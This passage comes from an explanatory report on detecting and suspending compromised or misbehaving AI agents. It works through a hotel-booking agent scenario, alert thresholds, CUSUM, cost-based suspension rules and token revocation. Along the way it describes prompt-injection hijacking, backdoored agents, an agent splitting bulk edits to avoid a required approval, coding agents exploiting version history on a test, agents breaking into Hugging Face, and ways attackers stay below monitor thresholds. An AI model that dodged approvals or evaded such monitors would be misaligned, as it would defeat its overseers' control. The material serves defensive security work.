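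Microsoft marks all six detections as offline, meaning it calculates them after the sign-in. It says offline findings can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports, compared with five to ten minutes for real-time ones. Harbor made all its changes in 75 minutes. These detections could therefore help the company block an agent's later sign-ins, but it could not rely on them to stop an action in progress. Microsoft protects human users faster by checking in real time for unfamiliar sign-in properties and known attackers' addresses.

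Microsoft's newer products may narrow this gap. In July 2026 Datadog quoted the same statement that every agent detection was offline, and could not tell whether the feature was fully enabled. Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that a continuously updated view of each agent's risk had reached preview. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) describes its planned responses, which include removing write access while keeping read access, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Even a continuously updated view can depend on findings that arrive hours late, so a company should time a test alert before relying on it to interrupt an agent.

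### The same task by different paths

Baselines work best on software that does the same thing every time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how far agents fall short of this. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so any differences came from the models.

Yagubyan measured how similar the order of tool calls was in two runs. He counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If Harbor looks up a booking, changes it and replies in one run, and also checks the cancellation policy in another, the runs differ by one insertion and their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average across the study was 0.87. Average agreement was lower, at 0.69,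 for arguments, which are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as a date or a customer's name. It fell to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences on identical tasks. A monitor that flagged every unknown sequence would therefore raise alarms constantly. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that exact comparison treats two runs as different even if the only difference is one inserted action. *TraceAegis* (2025) avoids this problem by finding the parts of a run that stay stable and checking whether they meet set conditions.

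A monitor can tolerate variation in search terms and the wording of replies, but it should check customers, recipients and amounts strictly. Yagubyan found that runs with consistent tool order succeeded far more often (90.2% against 61.2%), while consistency of arguments made no clear difference, and concludes that differences in arguments are benign. That conclusion is fair for reliability but dangerous to apply to security. On the night of the incident, Harbor probably made its calls in a familiar order, looking up a booking, changing it, then looking up the next. The fault was in one argument, the customer the booking belonged to.

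### When the model changes

A baseline can become misleading as soon as an agent's underlying model changes. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) trained detectors to recognise agents with a backdoor, which is hidden harmful behaviour activated by a certain trigger. The data consisted of 1,198 runs on six models, half of them with a simulated backdoor. The detectors used 51 features covering timing, the order of actions, tool use and data flow.

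Detectors were right 92.7% of the time on the model they were trained on, but only 49.2% of the time on other models, which is no better than chance. Timing features varied most between models, while the order of actions was more stable. Training on all six models and including the model's identity as an input brought accuracy back to 90.6%.

The detectors would probably do worse in practice. The 92.7% accuracy figure combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it does not show how many harmless runs the detector would flag. Sanna also checked that every backdoored run differed measurably from normal on at least two features, so the test left out attacks that look ordinary. Finally, the detectors were trained on examples of the attacks they had to detect, whereas Ferncliff has no labelled examples of Harbor being hijacked.

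Sanna compared different models rather than successive versions of one, and an update may cause a smaller shift. But Ferncliff's provider had announced a new version the evening before the incident, so an unusual rhythm of calls that night would have been weak evidence of an attack. A company can reduce the problem by recording the model version with every log entry and starting a new baseline when it changes. It can also compare runs from before and after the change. *Hodoscope* (2026) automates this by finding actions much more common in one group of runs than in others, which a person then judges.

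Changes to tools cause similar trouble. If the booking API began returning results in pages of twenty, Harbor might need five calls where it used to need one, and its call rate would jump even though its work hadn't changed.

### A manipulated agent with a valid identity

An agent acting on an attacker's instructions still signs in with its own credential. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that a compromised agent can stay available and produce plausible routine output, while the signs of compromise appear in its sequence of tool calls or its messages to other agents. A backdoor in the model may leave no sign until its trigger appears.

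*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) is the most direct test of whether baselines can catch such agents. Shavit joined logged runs from AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with prompt injection attacks, into sessions of about 51 calls for twelve imaginary users. Some sessions contained one of three problems: another person took over partway through, the user's behaviour drifted gradually, or injected instructions hijacked the agent during an otherwise normal session.

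Two of the detectors used baselines of past tool use, arguments and timing. The third used a plan instead. Before the agent read any outside data, a language model listed the tools and arguments that the user's request should need, and ordinary code compared every call with that list. This table gives the share of problem calls that each method caught when it also flagged 5% of harmless calls. Random guessing would catch 5%.

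| Method | Takeover | Drift | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the same session | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Baseline from the user's earlier sessions | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| Check against the plan | 5% | 5% | 76% |

The baselines did little better than chance against hijacking, the case that matters most for prompt injection. The plan check detected hijacking much better but was useless against a takeover, because the new person's requests produced new plans, and the calls matched those plans perfectly. Even a 5% false-positive rate is high for a measurement made on every call, since it produces two or three false alarms in each session of 51 calls.

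Plan checks can also stop an action before it happens, since comparing it with the plan takes a few millionths of a second. In Shavit's replay of logged attacks on 76 test tasks, the leanest version cut the attacks' success rate from 45.7% to 4.3%. It also flagged something in 25.4% of legitimate tasks and blocked a tool call in 8.8%, mostly because the plan left out a tool or fixed an argument too narrowly.

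These numbers come from an older agent in artificial sessions. The same attack failed in all 20 of Shavit's runs on a newer model, so there was nothing for a defence to prevent. The replays also assume that a blocked agent would not look for another route, and no attacker tried to get around the check.

For Harbor, the outcome would depend on where the plan came from. Shavit treats the user's request as trustworthy and everything the agent reads later as suspect, but at Ferncliff the misleading words were in the ticket. A plan based on the ticket alone might have authorised changes at "the other properties", so the plan would also have to limit each ticket to the sender's own hotel.

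*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, also notes that some behaviour is anomalous only in relation to the task. Only four of the nine anomaly-detection methods it compares can give a result while the agent is still running. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes inspecting each pending action with simple rules and using a language model to examine only the actions those rules select, which reduces the computation needed to check actions in time.

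### Four agents, one spike

Imagine four versions of Harbor's night. In each, Harbor makes 214 changes between 02:00 and 04:00, so the score is 104 every time.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence besides the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | An outsider uses a stolen key, or a ticket contains planted instructions | Calls missing from Harbor's own log, or changes unrelated to the sender's hotel |
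| Malfunction | Harbor keeps repeating a change because a confirmation never arrives | Near-identical calls, errors, a recent update to the model or API |
| Unapproved means | Bulk edits need a manager's approval, so Harbor makes 214 single edits instead | A refused bulk edit just before the spike |
| Larger job | A hotel chain moves its check-out dates, and the owner assigns the work to Harbor | A record of the assignment, with changes that match it |

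Comparing the API's log with Harbor's own can reveal a stolen key, but not planted instructions, because Harbor's own program carries those out. To detect those, the team has to compare what the ticket asked for with what Harbor changed. Even that may not separate an attack from a malfunction, since an honest customer could have written the same ambiguous sentence, and no log records what the customer intended. But Harbor should not be changing other hotels' bookings in either case, so the team can block the changes before it knows which one it is dealing with.

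A repeating fault is usually easier to spot. One method in the survey of agent logs detects recurring patterns of calls with nearly the same content, which suggest that an agent is stuck in a loop.

The agent that avoids the approval step may be making the changes the hotels want, so its behaviour is forbidden but not obviously harmful. The spike is a poor guide to this behaviour, because if Harbor split up bulk edits every night, 214 changes would become its baseline and the score would fall to zero. Comparing Harbor with other agents might still reveal the habit. *Hodoscope* used this kind of comparison to rediscover a known trick, in which coding agents exploited a project's version history on a test of their ability to fix software.

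The larger job is a false positive, but only someone who knows about the assignment can be confident of that. Ferncliff could avoid the alarm by having the owner register the job beforehand, with the hotels involved, the type of change and an end time. Switching off alerts for the night would also avoid it, but would hide any hijacking during those hours. In Entra, closing the alarm by marking the agent "confirmed safe" sets the system to avoid flagging similar activity in future, whereas dismissing the risk keeps such alerts coming. Dismissal is the better choice for a job that will happen only once.

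## Where to set the threshold

Most alarms about agents will be false, even with a good monitor, because few agents are compromised at any one time. Suppose a company much larger than Ferncliff runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and on a typical day an attacker controls one of them. The monitor flags 95% of compromised sessions and only 1% of harmless ones.

| | Compromised | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
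| Sessions per day | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |
| Alarms per day, on average | 0.95 | 99.99 | 100.94 |

About 0.94% of alarms (0.95/100.94) are therefore real. Staff would face about 100 false alarms a day and roughly one real one.

People who overlook how rare real cases are commit the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the problem for a small computer network that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that never missed an intrusion would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems more than their ability to recognise attacks. The same is true here, where raising detection from 95% to 100% would make an alarm right 0.99%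 of the time, while cutting false positives from 1% to 0.01% would make it right 49% of the time.

Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms. But studies he found of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false, and in the example above 99% are false.

Test results can hide this problem. If a vendor tests the same monitor on sessions of which half are attacks, 99% of its alarms will be right. A buyer has to recalculate that figure using the share of attacks among its own sessions.

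A very low false-positive rate is also hard to prove. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a simple check that recomputes an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned. The check flagged none of 63 healthy runs, whereas a statistical monitor flagged 17%. But zero alarms in 63 runs is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, which would mean almost 500 false alarms a day at the larger company. Another check in the paper flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, and its true rate could still be high enough to cause about 16 false alarms a day there.

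A single weak alarm raises the probability of compromise from 0.01% to 0.94%, and a second alarm of the same quality would raise it to about 47% if the two were independent. Two scores based on the same burst of activity are not independent, so they count as little more than one. A burst of booking changes together with a call from an unknown address is much stronger evidence.

### When a suspension is worth its cost

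An alarm that is almost certainly false can still justify action if acting does little enough harm. Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised, given all the evidence. Let D be the loss from suspending a harmless agent, and L the loss that a suspension would prevent if the agent is compromised.

- Suspending is a mistake if the agent is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D.
- Leaving the agent on is a mistake if it is compromised, so its expected cost is pL.

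Suspension is the cheaper choice when pL > (1 − p)D. Adding pD to both sides gives p(D + L) > D, and so

p > D / (D + L)

Suppose the larger company puts L at $500,000. Blocking one of the agent's tools while somebody investigates costs $200 if the agent is harmless, and suspending the agent fully costs $20,000.

| Response | D | Threshold, D/(D + L) | Justified by an alarm that is right 0.94% of the time? |
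|---|---|---|---|
| Block one tool | $200 | 0.04% | Yes |
| Full suspension | $20,000 | 3.8% | No |

The daily totals lead to the same conclusion. Fully suspending an agent after each of the day's roughly 100 alarms would cost around $2 million and prevent $475,000 in losses on average. Blocking one tool after each alarm would cost about $20,000.

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses the same reasoning to choose how sensitive a detector should be. It analyzes a simulated day on an air force network, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, and assumes that missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. At the best setting under these assumptions, one detector caught 72% of intrusions and flagged 0.015% of harmless sessions. About three in four of its alarms would have been false, but responding to every one was still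 right, because at that cost ratio a response is justified whenever the probability of an intrusion exceeds about 0.2%.

It can be reasonable to restrict an agent that is probably innocent, even if doing so seems unfair. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a parallel from banking. A bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraud costs the bank the whole amount, while a refusal annoys a customer.

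#### Choosing between two restrictions

Each threshold in the table is for choosing a response over doing nothing. A team that can block a tool should also compare full suspension with the block. Suppose the block would prevent $400,000 of the $500,000 loss. Full suspension would then prevent the remaining $100,000 but cost another $19,800 if the agent is harmless, so it is worth adding only when p exceeds 19,800/119,800, or 16.5%.

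| Probability of compromise | Expected cost of doing nothing | Of blocking one tool | Of full suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94% | $4,700 | $1,100 | $19,800 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $10,200 | $18,000 |
| 47% | $235,000 | $47,100 | $10,600 |

At 10%, full suspension is much better than doing nothing but worse than blocking the tool. A company whose only control is an off switch would be right to suspend the agent at this point. Milder forms of quarantine let a company wait for stronger evidence before stopping all the agent's work.

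### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule requires a probability, but most monitors produce only a score. A count four standard deviations above normal, for example, does not by itself give the probability that the agent is compromised. A company can estimate that probability by checking what fraction of past alarms with similar scores were real, but most companies have few confirmed cases. Elkan points out that some common classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme, even though they rank cases in roughly the right order. With such a monitor, choosing a cut-off by testing is safer than putting its stated probability into the formula.

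D and L also need the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset that counts lost profit as a cost of refusing a good applicant but assigns no cost to refusing a bad one. The bank's cash position after a refusal is the same either way. Suspending an agent similarly stops its legitimate work whether or not somebody has hijacked it. If a compromise would cost $520,000 and the suspension costs $20,000 in lost work in both cases, L should be the difference, $500,000.

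The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $500,000 as equal to a certain loss of $5,000. A large company can reason that way because its good and bad luck average out. The threshold should be lower if the loss would bankrupt the company or endanger a patient, and higher if suspending the agent could endanger somebody.

Another assumption is that the suspension prevents the entire loss. If it reaches only some of the systems the agent uses and prevents half the loss, L falls to $250,000 and the threshold for full suspension rises from 3.8% to 7.4%.

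Shared identities can change the calculation more than any of these. The monitor flags individual sessions, but a suspension usually applies to an identity. If 2,000 of the company's daily sessions ran under one shared account, false alarms alone would suspend that account about 20 times a day. D would have to include the work of every session using the account.

The people who choose the threshold may not bear both costs. A security team that answers for breaches but not for lost work has a reason to set D too low, and the head of a busy support department has the opposite incentive. At Ferncliff, much of L would fall on hotels and their guests, who have no say in the threshold. The company should therefore agree on both figures before an incident, with both the agent's owner and the security team taking part.

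### The price of waiting

A team can investigate an agent before deciding whether to suspend it for good or leave it on, but a compromised agent may go on doing damage in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, because acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

To put a price on waiting, let r be the damage a compromised agent does per minute and d the cost per minute of suspending a harmless one. If the investigation takes T minutes and settles the matter, leaving the agent on has an expected cost of prT, and suspending it has an expected cost of (1 − p)dT. T cancels out, so the team should suspend first when

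p > d / (d + r)

Suppose each wrong booking change costs $50 to fix and halting Harbor costs $10 a minute in delayed support. At Harbor's pace of almost three changes a minute, r is about $143 and the threshold is 6.5%. By 08:25, Ferncliff's team had a customer complaint and a log of changes to 19 hotels under one ticket, so the probability that something was wrong was far above the threshold.

Most suspensions also have a fixed cost, such as the cost of restarting the agent and finding its half-finished tasks. If that cost is $300, the threshold is about 22% for a ten-minute investigation but 9.5% for an hour-long one. A team that expects a longer investigation therefore needs less evidence to suspend the agent before investigating.

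Many investigations take a long time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that detection and response in agent incidents take hours or even days. The survey had 445 responses, and Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for it.

An action can do most of its damage early. The export of guest records probably did most of its harm within minutes, so a suspension an hour later would have prevented little of it. For such actions, L falls almost to zero before anybody has read the alarm, and only an automatic response or never having granted the permission would help. If an agent sends slightly wrong replies to customers, an hour's delay does little harm, and a person can take the time to ask the agent's owner.

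### Detecting slow changes

The scores in the previous section treat each night separately, so an intruder who makes only a few extra changes each night may never trigger an alarm. Cumulative-sum detection, usually called CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest count, μ is the normal average, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. Quiet nights reduce the sum S, but it never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset an intruder's later activity. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

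Harbor normally makes about 6 changes between 02:00 and 04:00, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose somebody with a copy of its key adds about three a night. With k = 1 and h = 10, the sum behaves like this:

| Night | Changes | Single-night score, z | Cumulative sum, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 2.5 | 10 (alarm) |

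No single night reaches three standard deviations, but the sum triggers an alarm on the fifth night. On Harbor's ten ordinary nights from the previous section, the sum never rises above 2. Lowering h to 4 would have caught the intruder on the second night, but lowering it to 2 would have caused a false alarm on one of the ordinary nights.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the same trade-off with a change too small to see by eye. After 500 measurements, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. A threshold of 2 detects the change 60 measurements after it happens. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it causes a false alarm at measurement 112.

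They also give the shortest average delay that any method can achieve when false alarms are rare. For bell-shaped data it is roughly

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / (δ²/2)

where α is the rate of false alarms and δ is the size of the change in standard deviations. CUSUM comes close to this limit if the monitor knows what the data look like before and after the change. For the intruder who adds three changes a night, δ is 1.5. Allowing one false alarm in 1,000 nights gives a delay of about six nights, and allowing one in 10,000 gives about eight. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore costs only two more nights.

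Real monitors fall short of this limit because they don't know exactly what an attack will look like. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to text from language models, the theoretical minimum delay at a 1% false-alarm rate was about 1.3 tokens (words or parts of words). The detector took 11 to 13 tokens on average, counting only the cases it caught.

#### Tests on agents

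Dubey used CUSUM, which adds up evidence across steps, to detect failing agents, such as ones stuck in loops, and set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy runs would cross it. When at least nine steps followed the start of a failure, CUSUM caught 40 percentage points more failures than a detector that judged each step separately. When three or fewer steps followed, the advantage was only 9 points.

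The threshold did not carry over to another model. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on a second doing the same tasks, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and did no better than chance at ranking failing runs above healthy ones. It worked well again after recalibration on the second model. When an agent's model is updated, the company therefore has reason to suspend the automatic response, or limit it to the mildest restriction, until the threshold has been rechecked.

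Some monitors halve the weight of old evidence every few minutes, so whether they reach their threshold depends partly on how fast the agent acts. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 coding runs through such a monitor, changing only the pause between actions. With pauses of one second or less, the monitor raised an almost constant alarm in all 20 runs. At 60 seconds it reached its threshold in only one run, and at 150 seconds in none. If a company tuned this kind of monitor on a fast agent and then added a human approval step, the extra waiting alone could stop it from raising alarms.

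A CUSUM (cumulative sum) alarm that counted actions instead of seconds gave identical alarms at every speed, but it fired too often, typically 26 times in runs of 25 to 59 actions. Firing only when a score first crossed the threshold, and not again until it had clearly fallen, cut the number to three or fewer. None of Modgil's methods matched the moments when people thought somebody should step in.

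### Automatic action or human approval

A company can let software suspend agents, require a person to approve each suspension, or let software apply a mild restriction that a person then reviews.

| Arrangement | Delay before the agent loses access | Effect of 100 false alarms a day | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic full suspension | Seconds | 100 needless stoppages | Near-certain signals, such as use of a decoy credential |
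| Human approval first | Minutes to hours | 100 reviews while agents keep running | Slow damage, or an agent that is very costly to stop |
| Automatic restriction, then review | Seconds | 100 brief restrictions and 100 reviews | Uncertain alarms about fast agents |

Human reviewers can consider facts that monitors lack, such as whether an owner assigned a large job that morning. But at 15 minutes per alarm, 100 alarms a day would take 25 hours of work. Reviewers who find 99 false alarms for each real one will be tempted to approve or dismiss them without much thought. Restricting an agent's access before review doesn't reduce the number of reviews, but it makes a late or careless review less harmful because the agent has already lost its most dangerous access.

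AWS advises customers to automate containment above a set severity level. It advises against purely manual quarantine because an affected agent can keep running for hours. In its recommended sequence, software saves the agent's memory, sessions and pending work, attaches a deny-all policy, and then signals dependent systems to switch to a fallback. A deny-all policy is a full suspension, so on the figures above the severity level should correspond to a probability of at least 3.8%, or at least 16.5% if a narrower block is available.

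AWS also recommends that more than one person authorise an agent's return. This guards against restoring a hijacked agent too soon, but it makes mistaken suspensions last longer. If finding a second approver at night takes three hours, D should include those hours, and the threshold for automatic suspension should rise accordingly.

Some companies already restrict human accounts automatically and review the restriction afterward. Microsoft's attack disruption service can suspend an account it detects as compromised before staff get involved. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how staff can then examine the incident and release the account.

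#### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began paging staff at any hour for the most serious alerts from its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. It is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

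The rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, they traced an alert to a known evaluation and let it continue. Under the new rule, they would also have to show that the alert was false. In terms of the cost rule, OpenAI has set a very low threshold that takes effect after half an hour. That suits an internal evaluation, which usually loses little from a pause. A payment service could lose much more, and might apply the same deadline to one risky function instead of the whole agent.

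An agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. Harbor would have made about 86 more changes. OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so an agent could keep running for an hour if both stages took the full time. In the Hugging Face case, however, response speed was not the main problem, since OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

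#### What organisations do now

Automatic blocking appears to be uncommon, based on survey figures the Cloud Security Alliance published in April 2026. The same survey found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises.

| When an agent exceeds its scope | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The action requires human approval | 38% |
| The organisation must log the action | 24% |
| The organisation blocks the action automatically | 11% |

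These figures concern individual actions, so they don't show how many organisations would suspend the agent. Requiring approval can effectively restrict an agent if it can't act until someone answers. Logging doesn't stop an action, although it may help investigators later.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the report on that survey, adds that 59% of respondents described monitoring as largely periodic. A company that checks its agents once a day cannot interrupt a 75-minute incident, whatever threshold it chooses. More frequent monitoring or narrower permissions would probably help it more than a better formula for the threshold.

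### Attackers who stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows the threshold can stay under it. Axelsson expected skilled intruders to vary their methods to avoid detection. They can also slowly shift an adaptive baseline. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a self-adjusting threshold for networks of agents, meant to hold false alarms at a chosen long-run rate. This would keep the workload predictable, but a patient attacker might be able to push the threshold up in the same way.

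CUSUM makes hiding harder but doesn't prevent it. With one false alarm allowed per 1,000 nights, the formula above gives a minimum detection delay of about 6 nights for an intruder who adds three changes a night to Harbor's usual total, and about 55 nights for one who adds only one. The faster intruder would make about 18 changes before detection and the slower one about 55. Halving the pace of an attack quadruples the time it takes to detect, so the attacker makes twice as many changes in total.

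Other controls therefore have to limit what a patient attacker can do. If Ferncliff replaced Harbor's key every 30 days, someone with a stolen copy who added one change a night could make at most 30 changes before having to steal the new key. Checks that don't depend on volume are better still, because a single event can trigger them, such as a change to a hotel that did not send the ticket or any use of a decoy credential.

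Keeping the threshold secret gives some protection, but attackers can test a system and watch when it reacts. A company can also review a few randomly chosen sessions that raised no alarm each day. Even an attacker who works slowly then risks discovery, and the reviews help the company estimate how many attacks its monitor misses.

### Suspensions that an attacker causes

Attackers can also trigger a suspension deliberately, by making a harmless agent look dangerous so that the company stops its own service. Suppose somebody sends Ferncliff a ticket asking Harbor to export every guest record, and Harbor tries. If the attempt triggers full suspension, one message cuts off support for every hotel. The attacker needs no stolen credential and can send another message as soon as Harbor's access is restored.

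This undermines the cost rule, because D and the rate of false alarms no longer depend on chance. The attacker chooses when false alarms happen and will pick the time when a stoppage costs most, such as the first morning of a holiday weekend. Many false alarms can also hide a real intrusion. Axelsson mentions old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

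Exempting important agents from automatic suspension would remove this weakness but make those agents the best ones to hijack. Microsoft lets administrators exclude accounts from its automatic containment but recommends against it. An attacker could also get around a daily limit on automatic suspensions by using it up with false alarms before starting the real attack.

A better defence is to make the automatic response less disruptive. Harbor never needs to export guest records, so blocking exports hardly disrupts Ferncliff's work and gives the attacker nothing. The company can also hold the suspicious ticket and limit the account that sent it, while Harbor keeps working for everyone else. The attempted export still deserves attention, because it shows that a ticket can manipulate Harbor even if nobody has stolen its key.

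Full suspension should depend on evidence that an outsider cannot easily produce. Anyone on the internet can send failed sign-ins under Harbor's name, so failed sign-ins alone should never suspend it. A successful call with Harbor's credential from an unknown address is harder for an outsider to produce, because the caller must have the credential or control a program that has it.

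## Making a suspension take effect everywhere

Suppose Ferncliff's team decides at 08:25 that the evidence justifies suspending Harbor. An administrator disables Harbor's account at the identity provider. A minute later the console lists the agent as suspended, but Harbor may still be changing bookings at 08:40.

One reason is that many access tokens are self-contained. The provider signs the token, and the booking API checks the signature, permissions and expiry time without contacting the provider. Disabling Harbor's account doesn't change a token the provider has already signed, so the API keeps accepting it until it expires. Entra normally re-evaluates its access policies when somebody requests a new token. Microsoft says such requests typically happen when the old token expires or after a critical security event.

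Gateways cause a similar delay when they store decisions. If a gateway confirmed at 08:20 that Harbor could change bookings and it stores decisions for half an hour, it will allow changes until 08:50.

Some systems never receive the suspension order. The real Harbor used a static API key, which the identity provider did not check. Disabling Harbor's account at the identity provider would have left the key working until somebody also blocked it at the booking API.

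The harm depends on the agent's speed as well as the delay. An agent that makes one call a second on a token with an hour left can make 3,600 more calls. In general, the number of further calls is at most

N = r × T

where r is the number of calls per second and T is the number of seconds until every service refuses them. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, points out that a one-minute delay hardly matters for a person who makes one request a second, but lets an agent making 100 a second complete 6,000. At Harbor's pace of one change every 21 seconds, a full hour would allow about 171 more altered bookings. If the suspension came at a random point in a one-hour token's life, the average would be half that.

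### Short tokens, checks and pushed events

#### Short-lived tokens

The simplest remedy is to make tokens expire sooner. With five-minute tokens, the agent making one call a second could make at most 300 more calls. Each agent would renew its token 12 times an hour, so a company with 1,000 agents would handle 12,000 renewals an hour instead of 1,000. If the identity provider went down, all 1,000 agents would stop within five minutes.

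Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes for human users, but found that they made its services less pleasant to use and less reliable without eliminating the risk (*Continuous access evaluation*). The inconvenience matters less for agents, because their programs can renew a token without interrupting anybody, but the reliability problem remains.

An issuer can also limit the number of calls instead of the time. South recommends this for fast agents, because the possible damage stays bounded even if a revocation arrives late. Parakhin, who works for the identity company Okta, simulated an agent making 100 calls per time step:

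| Method | Unauthorised calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Token that lasts 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Check on use, with network and checking delays | 2,400 |
| Pushed revocation that takes 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| Token good for 50 calls | 50 |

A faster agent uses up its 50 calls sooner but can't exceed them. But the limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with several permissions, or several sub-agents, could make more than 50 calls in total. If many gateways accept the same token, they also need a shared count. The limit also doesn't protect guest records if an agent can export all of them in one call.

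#### Checking each call with the issuer

A service can instead check the token with the issuer every time an agent presents it, which is called introspection in OAuth. A suspension then takes effect at the next call. But an agent making one call a second requires 3,600 checks an hour, or 3.6 million for 1,000 such agents, and every call has to wait for the issuer's response.

Gateways can reduce the load by polling the revocation service at intervals. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured a gateway that polled every five seconds and cached each answer for five seconds. After a revocation, the gateway took 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most to refuse all requests. In 5.2 seconds, the agent in the example could make about five more calls.

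When the gateway can't reach the issuer, it must either allow the call (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Failing open keeps harmless agents working, but an attacker who can break the connection to the issuer can also keep a suspended agent running. Failing closed prevents that, but an outage at the issuer then stops every agent in the company. In its failure tests, the *Sovereign Execution Broker* gateway failed closed once its stored answer had expired.

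A company can make a different choice for each type of action. Ferncliff could fail open when Concierge reads room descriptions, because a few unauthorised reads would do little harm, and fail closed for refunds and exports. Where a gateway fails open, a short token lifetime still limits how long a suspended agent can keep using its access.

#### Pushed security events

With pushed events, the issuer notifies services of a suspension without waiting for them to check. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such messages between systems, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines messages about changes to access. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users" as well as devices, sessions and applications.

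If Ferncliff's booking API subscribed to these events, a suspension would work roughly like this:

1. An administrator suspends Harbor at the identity provider.
2. The provider sends the API a signed message that Harbor's session is no longer valid.
3. The API verifies the message, stores it and acknowledges it.
4. Harbor presents its token. The API finds the stored message and refuses the call, although the token hasn't expired.
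5. Harbor's program asks the provider for a new token, and the provider refuses.

This needs only one message per service for each suspension, however many calls the agent makes. Microsoft aims for near-real-time enforcement but warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to arrive, long enough for an agent making one call a second to make another 900. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day to apply, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy updates. A team that suspends an agent by removing it from a group may therefore wait much longer than one that disables its identity.

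Coverage is a bigger limitation for agents. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, these events apply to software identities only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's cloud services. Developers must opt in, and managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft handles for the customer, are excluded. Disabling an identity in Entra would not send an event to a company's own booking system unless someone had built that connection separately.

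Products from different vendors may also need to be tested together. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September to revise its interoperability rules and restart their review.

If the issuer or the connection fails, a service that relies on pushed events can't distinguish the failure from a period with no events, so it will keep accepting the token until it expires. This makes Microsoft's longer token lifetimes risky. Clients that support pushed events can receive tokens lasting up to 28 hours because events are expected to end access when necessary. If an event is lost, an agent making one call a second could make 100,800 more calls. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't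 necessarily good". For an agent that can move money, combining events with short-lived tokens is safer than using either alone, and a regular test message would help a service notice a broken connection.

The table compares the methods for agents that each make one call a second.

| Method | Longest usual delay | Further calls | Load | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 3,600 | 1 renewal an hour per agent | Agents work until their tokens expire, then stop |
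| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 300 | 12 renewals an hour per agent | The same, but within 5 minutes |
| Check on every call | Time for one check | 0 or 1 | 3,600 checks an hour per agent | Each gateway must fail open or closed |
| Poll every 5 seconds | About 5 seconds | About 5 | 720 polls an hour per gateway | The same choice, once stored answers expire |
| Pushed events | 15 minutes, by Microsoft's estimate | 900 | 1 message per suspension and service | Services accept the token until it expires |

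### Delivered, stored and still not enforced

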